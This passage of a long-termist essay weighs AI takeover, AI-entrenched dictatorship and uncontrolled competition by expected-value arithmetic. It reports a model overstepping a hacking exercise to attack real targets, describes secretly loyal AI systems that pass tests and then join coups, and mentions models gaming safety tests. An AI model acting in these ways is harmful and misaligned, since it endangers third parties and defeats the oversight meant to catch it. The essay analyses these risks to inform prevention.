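0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000

A billion dollars lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is one in a trillion for each $100. Multiplying that by 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ future lives gives their results of a trillion, a million and 100 expected lives saved per $100.

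Both percentages are judgements. The 0.1% has some support from surveys, since the median answer was 5% both among 352 AI researchers and at a conference on global catastrophic risks, but these are opinions about an event that has never happened. The 1% has no survey support. It is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, made when the only major foundation focusing on these issues was spending under $30 million a year on them. They say that this low spending is crucial to their argument. As spending grows, the next billion dollars should achieve less.

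A third judgement, that the catastrophe would be as bad as extinction, is easy to overlook because it is part of the catastrophe's definition. The table shows how the most cautious result, the one for 10¹⁴ future lives, changes as the assumptions get worse.

| Assumptions | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's own | 100 |
| The same 0.1% risk returns every century | 10 |
| An AI-led civilisation has 90% of the value of a human-led one | 10 |
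| $1 billion averts 0.001% of catastrophes instead of 1% | 0.1 |
| As in the row above, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% | 0.001 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | 0.025 |

The second row uses the two-state model. With a 0.1% risk in every century, human control lasts 100,000 years on average, a tenth of the million years used in the cautious estimate. Greaves and MacAskill calculate the 0.001 figure themselves. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they admit this is contentious.

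The nets do not come out ahead if just one percentage is made much worse. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the $1 billion has to avert only one catastrophe in 400,000. But that figure must be what remains after subtracting any catastrophes the spending causes, because some work meant to make AI safer might also help companies build powerful systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but less obviously so for each project in it.

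When the threshold is so low, the size of the percentages matters less than whether the spending does more good than harm and whether the outcome it prevents is worse than the alternative.

### Would an AI-led civilisation be worse?

MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought that AI systems which disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Preventing takeover therefore improves the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than a human-led one. The view that extinction is bad for the long run requires only the belief that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one.

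He suspects that most readers will think an AI-led future would be worse than a human-led one. He argues that anyone who also says nobody can tell whether one far-future civilisation would be better than another has no obvious grounds for making an exception for AI. If they can judge that a human-led future would be better than an AI-led one, they might also be able to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

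The case for preventing AI takeover is less vulnerable to two objections than the case for preventing extinction. On some views in population ethics, extinction deprives nobody of anything, because the people who would have lived never exist. Greaves and MacAskill argue that takeover is bad even on most of these views, because a large population will exist either way and takeover affects how well it lives. Similarly, if the future is likely to contain more misery than happiness, averting extinction would be a mistake, but improving the lives of whoever exists would still be worthwhile.

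This advantage depends on whether the future contains conscious beings. If people have died out and the AI systems running the galaxy have no experiences, the future is empty in the sense relevant to those views, however much the systems do, and takeover would be very like extinction. If the systems are conscious, their lives count. Greaves and MacAskill's population figures include any descendants of humanity with comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". By that standard, a takeover might not greatly reduce the number of lives, so most of the loss would have to come from those lives being worse.

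#### Fragile values

In *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known reason to expect a large loss. He argues that what people value has many parts, and that a future missing even one of them could lose nearly all its worth. In one of his examples, a powerful system with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Goals close to human ones are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a system whose goals came about by accident would almost certainly not share ours.

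Today's AI systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and developers then train them to behave as people want, so their goals are not random. A system trained this way could care about much of what people care about and still be unwilling to give up control. Yudkowsky would reply that goals close to human values are not good enough. The disagreement depends on how steeply the value of the future falls as a system's goals move away from human values, which nobody has a way to measure.

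If value is so fragile that small errors are ruinous, most of the futures people might choose would be ruined too, because people disagree about what matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, rejects the all-or-nothing view that everything depends on alignment. Even with aligned AI, a small group might seize power, or society might settle the rights of digital beings badly. Suppose an AI-led future would achieve 1% of the best possible value. If human-led futures would achieve 100%, an AI takeover would lose 99 percentage points of that value, but if they would achieve 10% on average, it would lose only nine. A nine-point loss is still large over a million years, but it is much smaller than the all-or-nothing view implies.

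#### Successors as good as people, or better

Greaves and MacAskill cite leading theories of mind that allow non-biological consciousness, and conclude that AI workers in such a future could well have moral status. But the philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough to have a mind. If Searle was wrong, an AI-led civilisation could have great value even though no human chose its goals, or it could be worse than no civilisation at all if its workers suffered.

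Some writers go further and welcome AI successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they would have a strong moral reason to make way for them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

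Shiller's argument is more useful here because it gives a reason the successors would be better, namely that their creators would design them to live well. In a takeover, nobody would have succeeded in doing that. The systems would have whatever experiences happened to suit their goals, if they had experiences at all. So his argument shows that artificial successors could be better than people, but not whether systems that took over would be.

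Even a modest chance that an AI-led civilisation would be better than a human-led one can matter a lot in an expected-value calculation. Someone might give a 70% chance that it would be worthless, a 20% chance that it would be as good, and a 10% chance that it would be twice as good. Its expected value would then be 40% of the human-led alternative's, so preventing takeover would still be well worth doing. But if the best case is ten times as good, the figure rises to 120%, and takeover has the higher expected value. A guess about the best case has reversed the conclusion, and the same weakness makes people suspicious of arguments that rely on very small chances of enormous populations.

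Keeping control is worth something even to a person who thinks AI successors might be better, provided that people would actually investigate the question and act on what they found. A human-led civilisation that came to agree with Shiller could still create such successors on purpose, after finding out whether they were conscious and what made their lives go well. But people who had lost control could not undo a takeover that turned out badly.

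Christiano gives a different reason for avoiding takeover, which is that it would end human self-determination. That would be a loss even if everyone were comfortable and the AI systems flourished. How much the loss matters depends on the moral theory. For a total utilitarian, the frustration of several billion people is small compared with the welfare of 10²⁴ lives, so anyone who opposes takeover mainly for this reason is relying on something other than Greaves and MacAskill's calculation.

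### The evidence on probability in late 2026

In his November 2026 lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells, he put the chance at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible, or roughly 21% a year if the risk were evenly spread. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

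These are the judgements of one well-placed expert, and others would give lower figures. Still, 10% in a year is a hundred times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed for a century. If we put 10% into their calculation and change nothing else, the cautious result rises from 100 lives per $100 to 10,000. But the benefit would be less persistent if the risk stayed at 10% every year, because preventing one takeover would then gain only about a decade of human control. For the gain to last, the risk would have to fall a long way, for instance because researchers learned how to align superintelligent systems or because governments kept anyone from building them.

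Outside evaluators were less alarmed about the systems that already existed. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made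 no redactions.

Safety that depends on AI models' limited abilities does not last as those abilities grow. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research, the step that starts the sudden route to takeover. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

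Whether a more capable system would be safe depends largely on how well alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in training. An incident from 2026 suggests that it can carry over poorly. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. Yet when testers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Its training had taught it to recognise the right answer but not to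 act on that answer reliably during a task.

Nine runs of one model with its safeguards off cannot show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, and none of them came close to a takeover. Good results would also be hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught them to game the tests. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations will change suddenly with scale.

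All this evidence concerns how likely people are to lose control, and tells us much less about what a civilisation run by such systems would be like or how long its goals would stay the same. Training that carries over only in part could leave a system willing to take control but still holding many of the other values it had learned from people. Takeover would then be likely, but its result would be less alien than a universe of paperclips. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether such a result would be nearly as good as a human-led future or nearly worthless.

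## Permanent rule by one leader, group or ideology

Entrenchment is the use of power, including AI, by a person or group to make their rule or ideology permanent. If researchers solved the alignment problem, advanced AI systems would reliably do what their owners want. People would then be much less likely to lose control to AI, but an owner who wanted to rule for ever could use these systems to help do it.

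Greaves and MacAskill describe one way a leader's rule could become permanent. An authoritarian country builds superintelligence first, far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. Its leader suppresses every competing ideology. AI police stop rebellions, and an AI army has no generals who might stage a coup. Before dying, the leader hands control to a superintelligent successor with the same goals. Engineers could write those goals into the system directly, train it on the leader's speech and behaviour, or scan the leader's brain and run a digital copy. The regime could then last as long as civilisation does.

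Some of these steps may be unnecessary. A regime could use AI to make its rule permanent at home without conquering other countries, and MacAskill's essay for Forethought points out that this would matter in the long run if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the capture of one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The same person doesn't have to stay in charge either. MacAskill thinks the persistence of a set of values matters much more than the persistence of a particular ruler or regime.

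### Why totalitarian regimes softened

Totalitarian regimes demand the complete submission of the population to the state. The best-known ones either fell quickly or became milder, and in his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan asks whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or a lucky accident. In extracts published on the economics site Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries, but a new generation of leaders wanted different things or could not bring themselves to do what their predecessors had done. John Alcorn, a reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, sums up Caplan's explanation as a "loss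 of nerve" that ended with Gorbachev.

Caplan thinks such regimes face a dilemma. A regime has to keep its future leaders from seeing how well people live elsewhere if they are to believe in the system, but if it cuts them off from the outside world, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals to fall behind.

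North Korea seems to fit this account. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and has handed power from father to son twice without softening much, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer. It has kept power by isolating its people, which has made the country poor. This shows that totalitarian regimes don't always soften over time, though not that isolation could keep one in power for a thousand years. There have been too few such regimes to conclude much more.

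Caplan thought biology might solve the succession problem. *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes a passage from his chapter in which a regime uses genetic tests to bar people inclined towards critical thinking from the party, and later breeds loyal citizens and raises them in state orphanages. A contributor to the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* objects that the randomness of inheritance almost always ruins such breeding plans within a few generations. Another replies that a regime with advanced genetic engineering might stay ahead of such a slow process. Either way, the regime would have to survive long enough for a new generation to grow up.

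### What AI changes

AI would give a ruler much quicker solutions. People who work for a dictator also want to survive, get rich or protect their families, so the dictator has to bargain with them or frighten them into ignoring those desires. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that developers who understood AI well enough could build systems that pursue one goal more single-mindedly than almost any person. A state staffed by such systems would have no officials waiting for the ruler to weaken.

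MacAskill illustrates this with a hypothetical Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AI system to imitate his personality closely. This Stalin could have lived indefinitely and filled every position in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that, without outside interference, the regime could then have lasted indefinitely. According to 80,000 Hours, the real Stalin had a life-extension programme.

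The example removes the generational change on which Caplan's account depends, because the copies would not be succeeded by younger leaders who grew up admiring Western living standards. It is less convincing about loyalty, because the copies would share Stalin's ambition and suspicion. Each might want the top job and suspect the others of plotting to take it. A ruler would probably do better with AI systems trained to obey, and with a few stored copies of the ruler to settle what the ruler would have wanted.

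Subjects could change as well as officials. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. The subjects of a permanent dictatorship might therefore approve of their leader because somebody had designed them to, unlike those in *The Handmaid's Tale*, many of whom secretly hate the regime. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need terror or surveillance, so a permanent dictatorship need not be totalitarian.

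All this assumes that somebody would want to rule permanently. MacAskill replies that holding on to power helps achieve almost any goal, and that rulers have often tried hard to destroy rival beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229 a crusade called by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Well-meaning rulers have a motive too, because giving up power risks letting someone worse take it. And a ruler who never aged could want the regime to last purely for their own benefit.

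### Seizing power inside a democracy

Greaves and MacAskill's scenario begins with an authoritarian country, but a small group could also use AI to take over a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how. People who seize power today need the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Advanced AI would weaken this check in several ways.

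The most direct route to permanent rule is open replacement, in which a head of state or military commander could put AI systems that obey them personally into jobs that people now do. A president with an army of machines that followed every order would no longer have to persuade any officers to help cancel an election.

Someone in charge of an AI project could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass this loyalty on, so a few people who tampered with one generation might control many later ones.

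A few senior people at a company or in a government could also gain power through exclusive access to superhuman AI for designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning. They could use that advantage to gather more power until nobody could stop them.

Control over the necessary computing power is already concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 machines and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Machines in the United States provided about 75% of the performance, and those in China 15%. The data cover only part of the world's capacity, but the pattern suggests coups inside democracies deserve at least as much attention as authoritarian countries getting ahead. Outsiders also depend on the companies for information about the strongest systems, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's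 risk report.

Concentrated computing power doesn't by itself let anyone stage a coup, because several companies compete, their staff can object or resign, and governments still have human armies. But MacAskill expects that if AI began to speed up its own development, even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. Today's balance between companies is therefore weak evidence about the balance when it would matter most.

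### How likely permanent rule is

In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand (reprinted in Econlib, 2008). He called this a guess. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it comes to about half a percentage point per century. 80,000 Hours' rough calculation puts the chance that stable totalitarianism will arise in roughly the next century below 1%.

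The two figures look similar, but Caplan's would count a regime that lasted a thousand years, whereas 80,000 Hours' covers only one that lasts many millennia or for ever. A thousand years is also well short of the 7,400 years that a difference had to last on Tarsney's pessimistic figures, even if humanity settled space. Neither estimate covers a permanent dictatorship whose subjects were happy with it.

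80,000 Hours' result depends heavily on one judgement, that a dictator who tried to become permanent, and had the technology to do it, would have about a 5% chance of success. 80,000 Hours expects technical obstacles, fierce resistance and unforeseen changes to defeat most attempts. If the chance were 50%, the total would be ten times higher. Resistance is the least certain of these obstacles, because AI police and soldiers would be used to suppress it. 80,000 Hours says its figure could easily be much too high or too low.

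### How bad it would be

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and 80,000 Hours argues that a permanent regime of that kind could be as bad as extinction or worse. But dictators have used terror partly because they feared being overthrown. A ruler with a loyal AI army would have much less to fear, so how people lived would depend more on what the ruler wanted for its own sake.

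That makes the ruler's character unusually important, and MacAskill thinks it would probably be bad. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He thinks such a person would be more likely than average to cause extremely bad outcomes, such as the torture of enemies for entertainment.

The chance that a permanent dictator would be cruel depends on how strongly the route to power favours cruel people. Suppose that 1% of those who might become dictator are dangerously cruel. If cruelty makes someone ten times as likely to succeed, about 9% of dictators will be cruel. If it makes them a hundred times as likely, about half will be. A long struggle through purges and murders may well favour cruelty that strongly. An executive who happens to be running the right AI project at the right moment has risen through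 a different process, which rewards ambition but not obviously sadism. Nobody has measured either effect, and historians can't test the personalities of dead dictators.

Even a decent ruler might go wrong for lack of opposition. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to justify their views to those who disagree, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. A society with many centres of power can also make bargains between moral outlooks, whereas under a dictator only one outlook counts. If one group cares most about wilderness and another about building great cities, each could get most of what it wants.

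The regime would also lose the turnover of leaders that made past regimes milder. Deng could reverse Mao's policies because Mao had died. If Mao had still been in charge, or an AI system had been carrying out his wishes, those policies would have stayed in place unless he changed his mind.

MacAskill accepts that a dictator could later give up power or think hard about what is right, so even a global dictatorship wouldn't settle the future completely. Superintelligent advisers could help a ruler reflect far better than any past ruler did, if the ruler wanted honest advice and hadn't trained them to flatter. A ruler might also be selfish but mild. One person's comforts could use only a tiny part of a galaxy's resources, so a little generosity would make everyone else rich. The loss would then be whatever people might have done with the remaining resources.

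The table uses invented scores and probabilities to show how much the answer depends on guesses about the ruler's character. An empty world scores 0 and the best free society scores 100. A cruel ruler scores −100, a mild ruler who wastes most of the opportunity scores 10, and a ruler who reflects well and acts on their conclusions scores 100.

| Chance that the ruler is cruel | Mild but wasteful | Wise | Expected score |
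|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | −25 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 26 |
| 1% | 39% | 60% | 63 |

In the first row, permanent rule is worse than extinction. In the last row, it could be better than freedom if free societies are also likely to waste their opportunities and would average, say, 50. The result also depends heavily on how bad the worst ruler could be. If a cruel ruler could cause enough suffering to score −1,000, the middle row would fall from 26 to −64.

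People disagree about permanent rule on moral as well as factual grounds. A total utilitarian would consider it very good for trillions of subjects designed to love their ruler to exist, if they were truly happy. People who value self-government for its own sake would see a serious loss, even though none of the subjects would complain.

Despite this wide range, entrenchment could still do harm. People who expect bad rulers have a clear reason to prevent it. Those who are unsure have a reason to wait, because a free society could still choose one of the better arrangements later, while the subjects of a bad permanent ruler could not escape. Waiting is worth less if a free society is likely to end in something worse.

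### What people can do now

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies set and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, check the systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. An army that bought its systems from three companies would be harder to corrupt by tampering with one company's systems.

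There is some evidence that checks for hidden loyalties can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which couldn't examine the model's internal workings or training data, failed. This suggests that auditors need such access, which a company's leaders could refuse. The test was easier than the real problem because the teams knew there was something to look for and nobody was trying to sabotage their work. A loyalty that stayed dormant until the system received a secret password would be harder to find.

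Rules built into an AI system are only as reliable as its training. A military system might explain correctly why coups are illegal and still obey an order to join one, just as Claude Mythos 5 could recognise a harmful attack and still carry it out.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country. It also suggests trying to ensure that the politicians and executives with the most power over superintelligence are responsible and accountable. Dispersing control makes it harder for any one group to get a decisive lead, but it may also give more people the means to build biological weapons. Preventing that could require the kind of surveillance and central authority that would be useful to a dictator. 80,000 Hours says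 it doesn't know how to weigh these dangers against each other.

Ordinary democratic safeguards, such as independent courts, a free press and limits on emergency powers, have a much longer record. But that record comes from countries where people did the governing and fighting, and the safeguards worked partly because enough of those people refused to go along with a coup. According to 80,000 Hours, organisations spend perhaps $10 million to $100 million a year on somewhat related problems, and it knew of nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism. NATO countries' military budgets, which totalled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, also help deter would-be conquerors, but they could do little to stop a coup at home and might pay for the weapons used in one.

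Spending to prevent such a regime could do more good per dollar than malaria nets even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Assume a 0.5% chance this century of an entrenched regime as bad as extinction, and 10¹⁴ future lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure. A programme costing $1 billion would then do more good than the same money spent on nets if it reduced that chance by one two-millionth of its value. This estimate assumes that the regime would last as long as civilisation and that the societies it took over would otherwise have stayed free. Like the takeover estimate, it leaves out any harm the spending did, such as helping the wrong people gain power.

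Timing matters more for this problem than for many others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, including agreements to share power after AGI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. Each side has a reason to accept limits on the winner while nobody knows who will win, but a side with a decisive lead no longer has that reason, and by then only its consent is still needed.

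## Uncontrolled competition, and the world government that might end it

Spreading power among many countries and companies makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, but it leaves them competing, and competition can change the world in ways that nobody planned. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He judges this by what the most powerful people would have chosen before the process began. Those who live with the result may well approve of it, because competition will have shaped their preferences too. But that approval wouldn't make it a chosen future, as Assadi explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. A chosen future can still include forms of competition such as elections, or markets that a government sets up on purpose, because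 somebody decided to have them.

### How farming spread

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, until almost everybody lived as farmers. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. With Stone Age technology, nobody could have organised a worldwide decision to keep foraging.

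The example has limits. Early farmers left no written record of what they would have preferred, and farming eventually led to industrial societies in which most people are richer and live longer than almost anyone before them. A change that nobody chose can therefore be bad for hundreds of generations and good later. In this case the improvement depended on new technology, which may not always keep arriving.

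### Two futures that competition might produce

Digital minds could evolve much faster than people. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines human minds running on computers and hiring specialist programs to do some of their thinking. They might start with arithmetic, then pay for help with language, and finally let a program make their personal decisions. Minds that kept doing these tasks themselves would be less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and would lose out to rivals that hired specialists. Eventually the economy might consist of specialist programs that no longer formed anything like a person. If none of them had experiences, the society would be rich and technologically advanced, but nobody would be there to benefit.

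In Bostrom's milder version, workers remain conscious but spend their lives on dull, repetitive tasks, because anyone who stops for music or friendship falls behind. He also considers whether art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. They might not, because digital minds may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Assadi mentions a happier possibility, that competition would favour minds that took more joy in their work.

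Even a small growth advantage, if it lasts, is enough for one group to become nearly the whole population. If 1% of digital minds never rested, and their numbers grew 1% a year faster than everybody else's, they would be 99% of the population after about 920 years. If the advantage were 1% a day, as it might be for minds that can copy themselves almost instantly, this would take about two and a half years. The minds that rest might still be as numerous and as well off as before. Bostrom would count even that as a disaster, because the others would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

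Settlers in space could face similar pressure. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonies that grow around stars and then launch "seeds" towards more distant ones. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the settlers whose way of life sustains the highest average speed stay near the frontier. After 100,000 years, a group that averages 9% of the speed of light will be 1,000 light years behind one that averages 10%, and will find the stars ahead of it already taken. Settlers also fall behind if they stop to enjoy what they have.

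This result depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If civilisation instead sent probes directly to very distant places, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies.

### Why the result might last

Farming societies were not a final result, because industry transformed them. Assadi gives two reasons why a later result might be more durable.

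Technology may stop changing. At present it changes so quickly that the practices best suited to one set of machines rarely spread everywhere before other machines arrive. Countries are also rich enough to put up with some disadvantages. Many, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, as Assadi notes. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can afford habits and beliefs that don't help them survive. The dreamtime could end if inventors ran out of large improvements while digital minds went on copying themselves. Most people would then live close to subsistence, and whichever practices competed best could remain the best indefinitely.

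The other reason is that competition may change what the competitors value. If digital minds gradually lost interest in everything but work, any government they later formed might end the competition but would still pursue the goals they had by then. This change in values could happen long before technology stopped improving. It would also be harder to reverse than competition that a society still disliked and would escape if it could, because a society that had come to want nothing else would have no reason to try.

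### Three ways to avoid it, and the chance that all three fail

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that help a group compete but that almost nobody wants. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to something like 95%. Political units have tended to grow throughout history, though no state has ever ruled the whole world.

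Strong coordination could end uncontrolled competition without a world government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They find it harder to coordinate when their security is at stake, because each hides its strength from the others and none can bind its future leaders. A weak country that gives up disputed land has no guarantee that its stronger neighbour won't demand more later.

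A strong defensive advantage would let each group ignore its rivals. For example, farmers could not displace the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands until the farmers had ships that could get there. A group with unusual values might compete as hard as everybody else until it had secure territory, then live as it wished. That would take patience, and the group's values would have to survive the period of competition.

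If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no figures. As an illustration, a 50% chance of failure at each step would give a minimum of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The formula uses conditional probabilities because the steps are not independent. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a government may also be unable to make lasting agreements. If that raises the second probability to 80%, the minimum becomes 20%.

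The assumption that nothing else could prevent the outcome is doubtful, though. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources whatever they ultimately wanted to do with them. Competition would then do little to favour one set of values over another, although groups that spent their resources early would still grow more slowly than groups that reinvested everything. There might also be too few generations for selection to have much effect, or competition might happen to produce an outcome that people would have chosen anyway.

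We can allow for this by adding a fourth factor, the chance that competition produces an evolutionary future when the three conditions fail. If that chance is 60%, the estimate falls from 12.5% to 7.5%. Assadi also says to reduce the figure to account for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first. If that chance is 20%, 6% remains. But the calculation leaves out two possibilities that would raise the figure: a world government might form and then collapse, or it might never use its power to restrain competition. So 12.5% is not a reliable minimum, but Assadi's more modest conclusion holds up. Anyone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future needs to be very confident about something, and the evidence doesn't justify such confidence.

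### World government as a lasting state

A world government strong enough to control competition could itself be a persistent state. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody helped to enforce. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, and might then remain stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies could prevent internal challenges.

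A singleton could change which ways of life succeed. In Bostrom's example of minds that hire programs to think for them, it could tax the hiring, subsidise conscious minds and ban the most dangerous kinds of competitor. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. Bostrom doubts that individuals could preserve what they valued by paying for it themselves, because each would be tempted to leave the cost to others, and more powerful rivals might take their property.

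Bostrom gives another argument for strong global institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or only moderately harmful, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, suppose anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost. Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate.

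A state might have to watch everyone all the time to stop the few people who would use such a weapon. Bostrom imagines people wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. Some dangers would also require global governance. For example, if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, perfect policing within countries would not stop governments from using it.

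Bostrom defines "devastation" as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilisation could probably recover from that, so the effects of preventing it once might not last millions of years. The argument matters more for the long run if the danger is extinction and never goes away. A one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of extinction would give civilisation about a thousand more years on average. If a world government lowered the risk to one in a million, the average would be a million years.

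Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, though Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still failed to get rid of most of their weapons, even though doing so would have saved them over $10 trillion. This shows how badly states can cooperate even when the danger is obvious, but it isn't evidence that a worse technology exists. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

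### Why its mistakes could be permanent

If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries limit the damage. Bostrom notes that they may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and useful inventions may reach it from abroad. None of this would happen under a singleton, because it would have no outside world. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

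A democratic world government could make these mistakes too. It might ban some kind of research for good reasons and never discover that the ban was preventing most of what it could have achieved. Like the totalitarian world state that worried Caplan, it would have no rivals to fall behind. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that stagnation could even make the totalitarian state more stable, because banning all change is easier than banning only the changes that threaten the regime.

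Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might protect itself by keeping many different societies within it. Regions could try different laws, and people could move to those whose laws worked. But the central government would still decide which experiments to permit, so this protection would be weakest if the central government itself had gone wrong.

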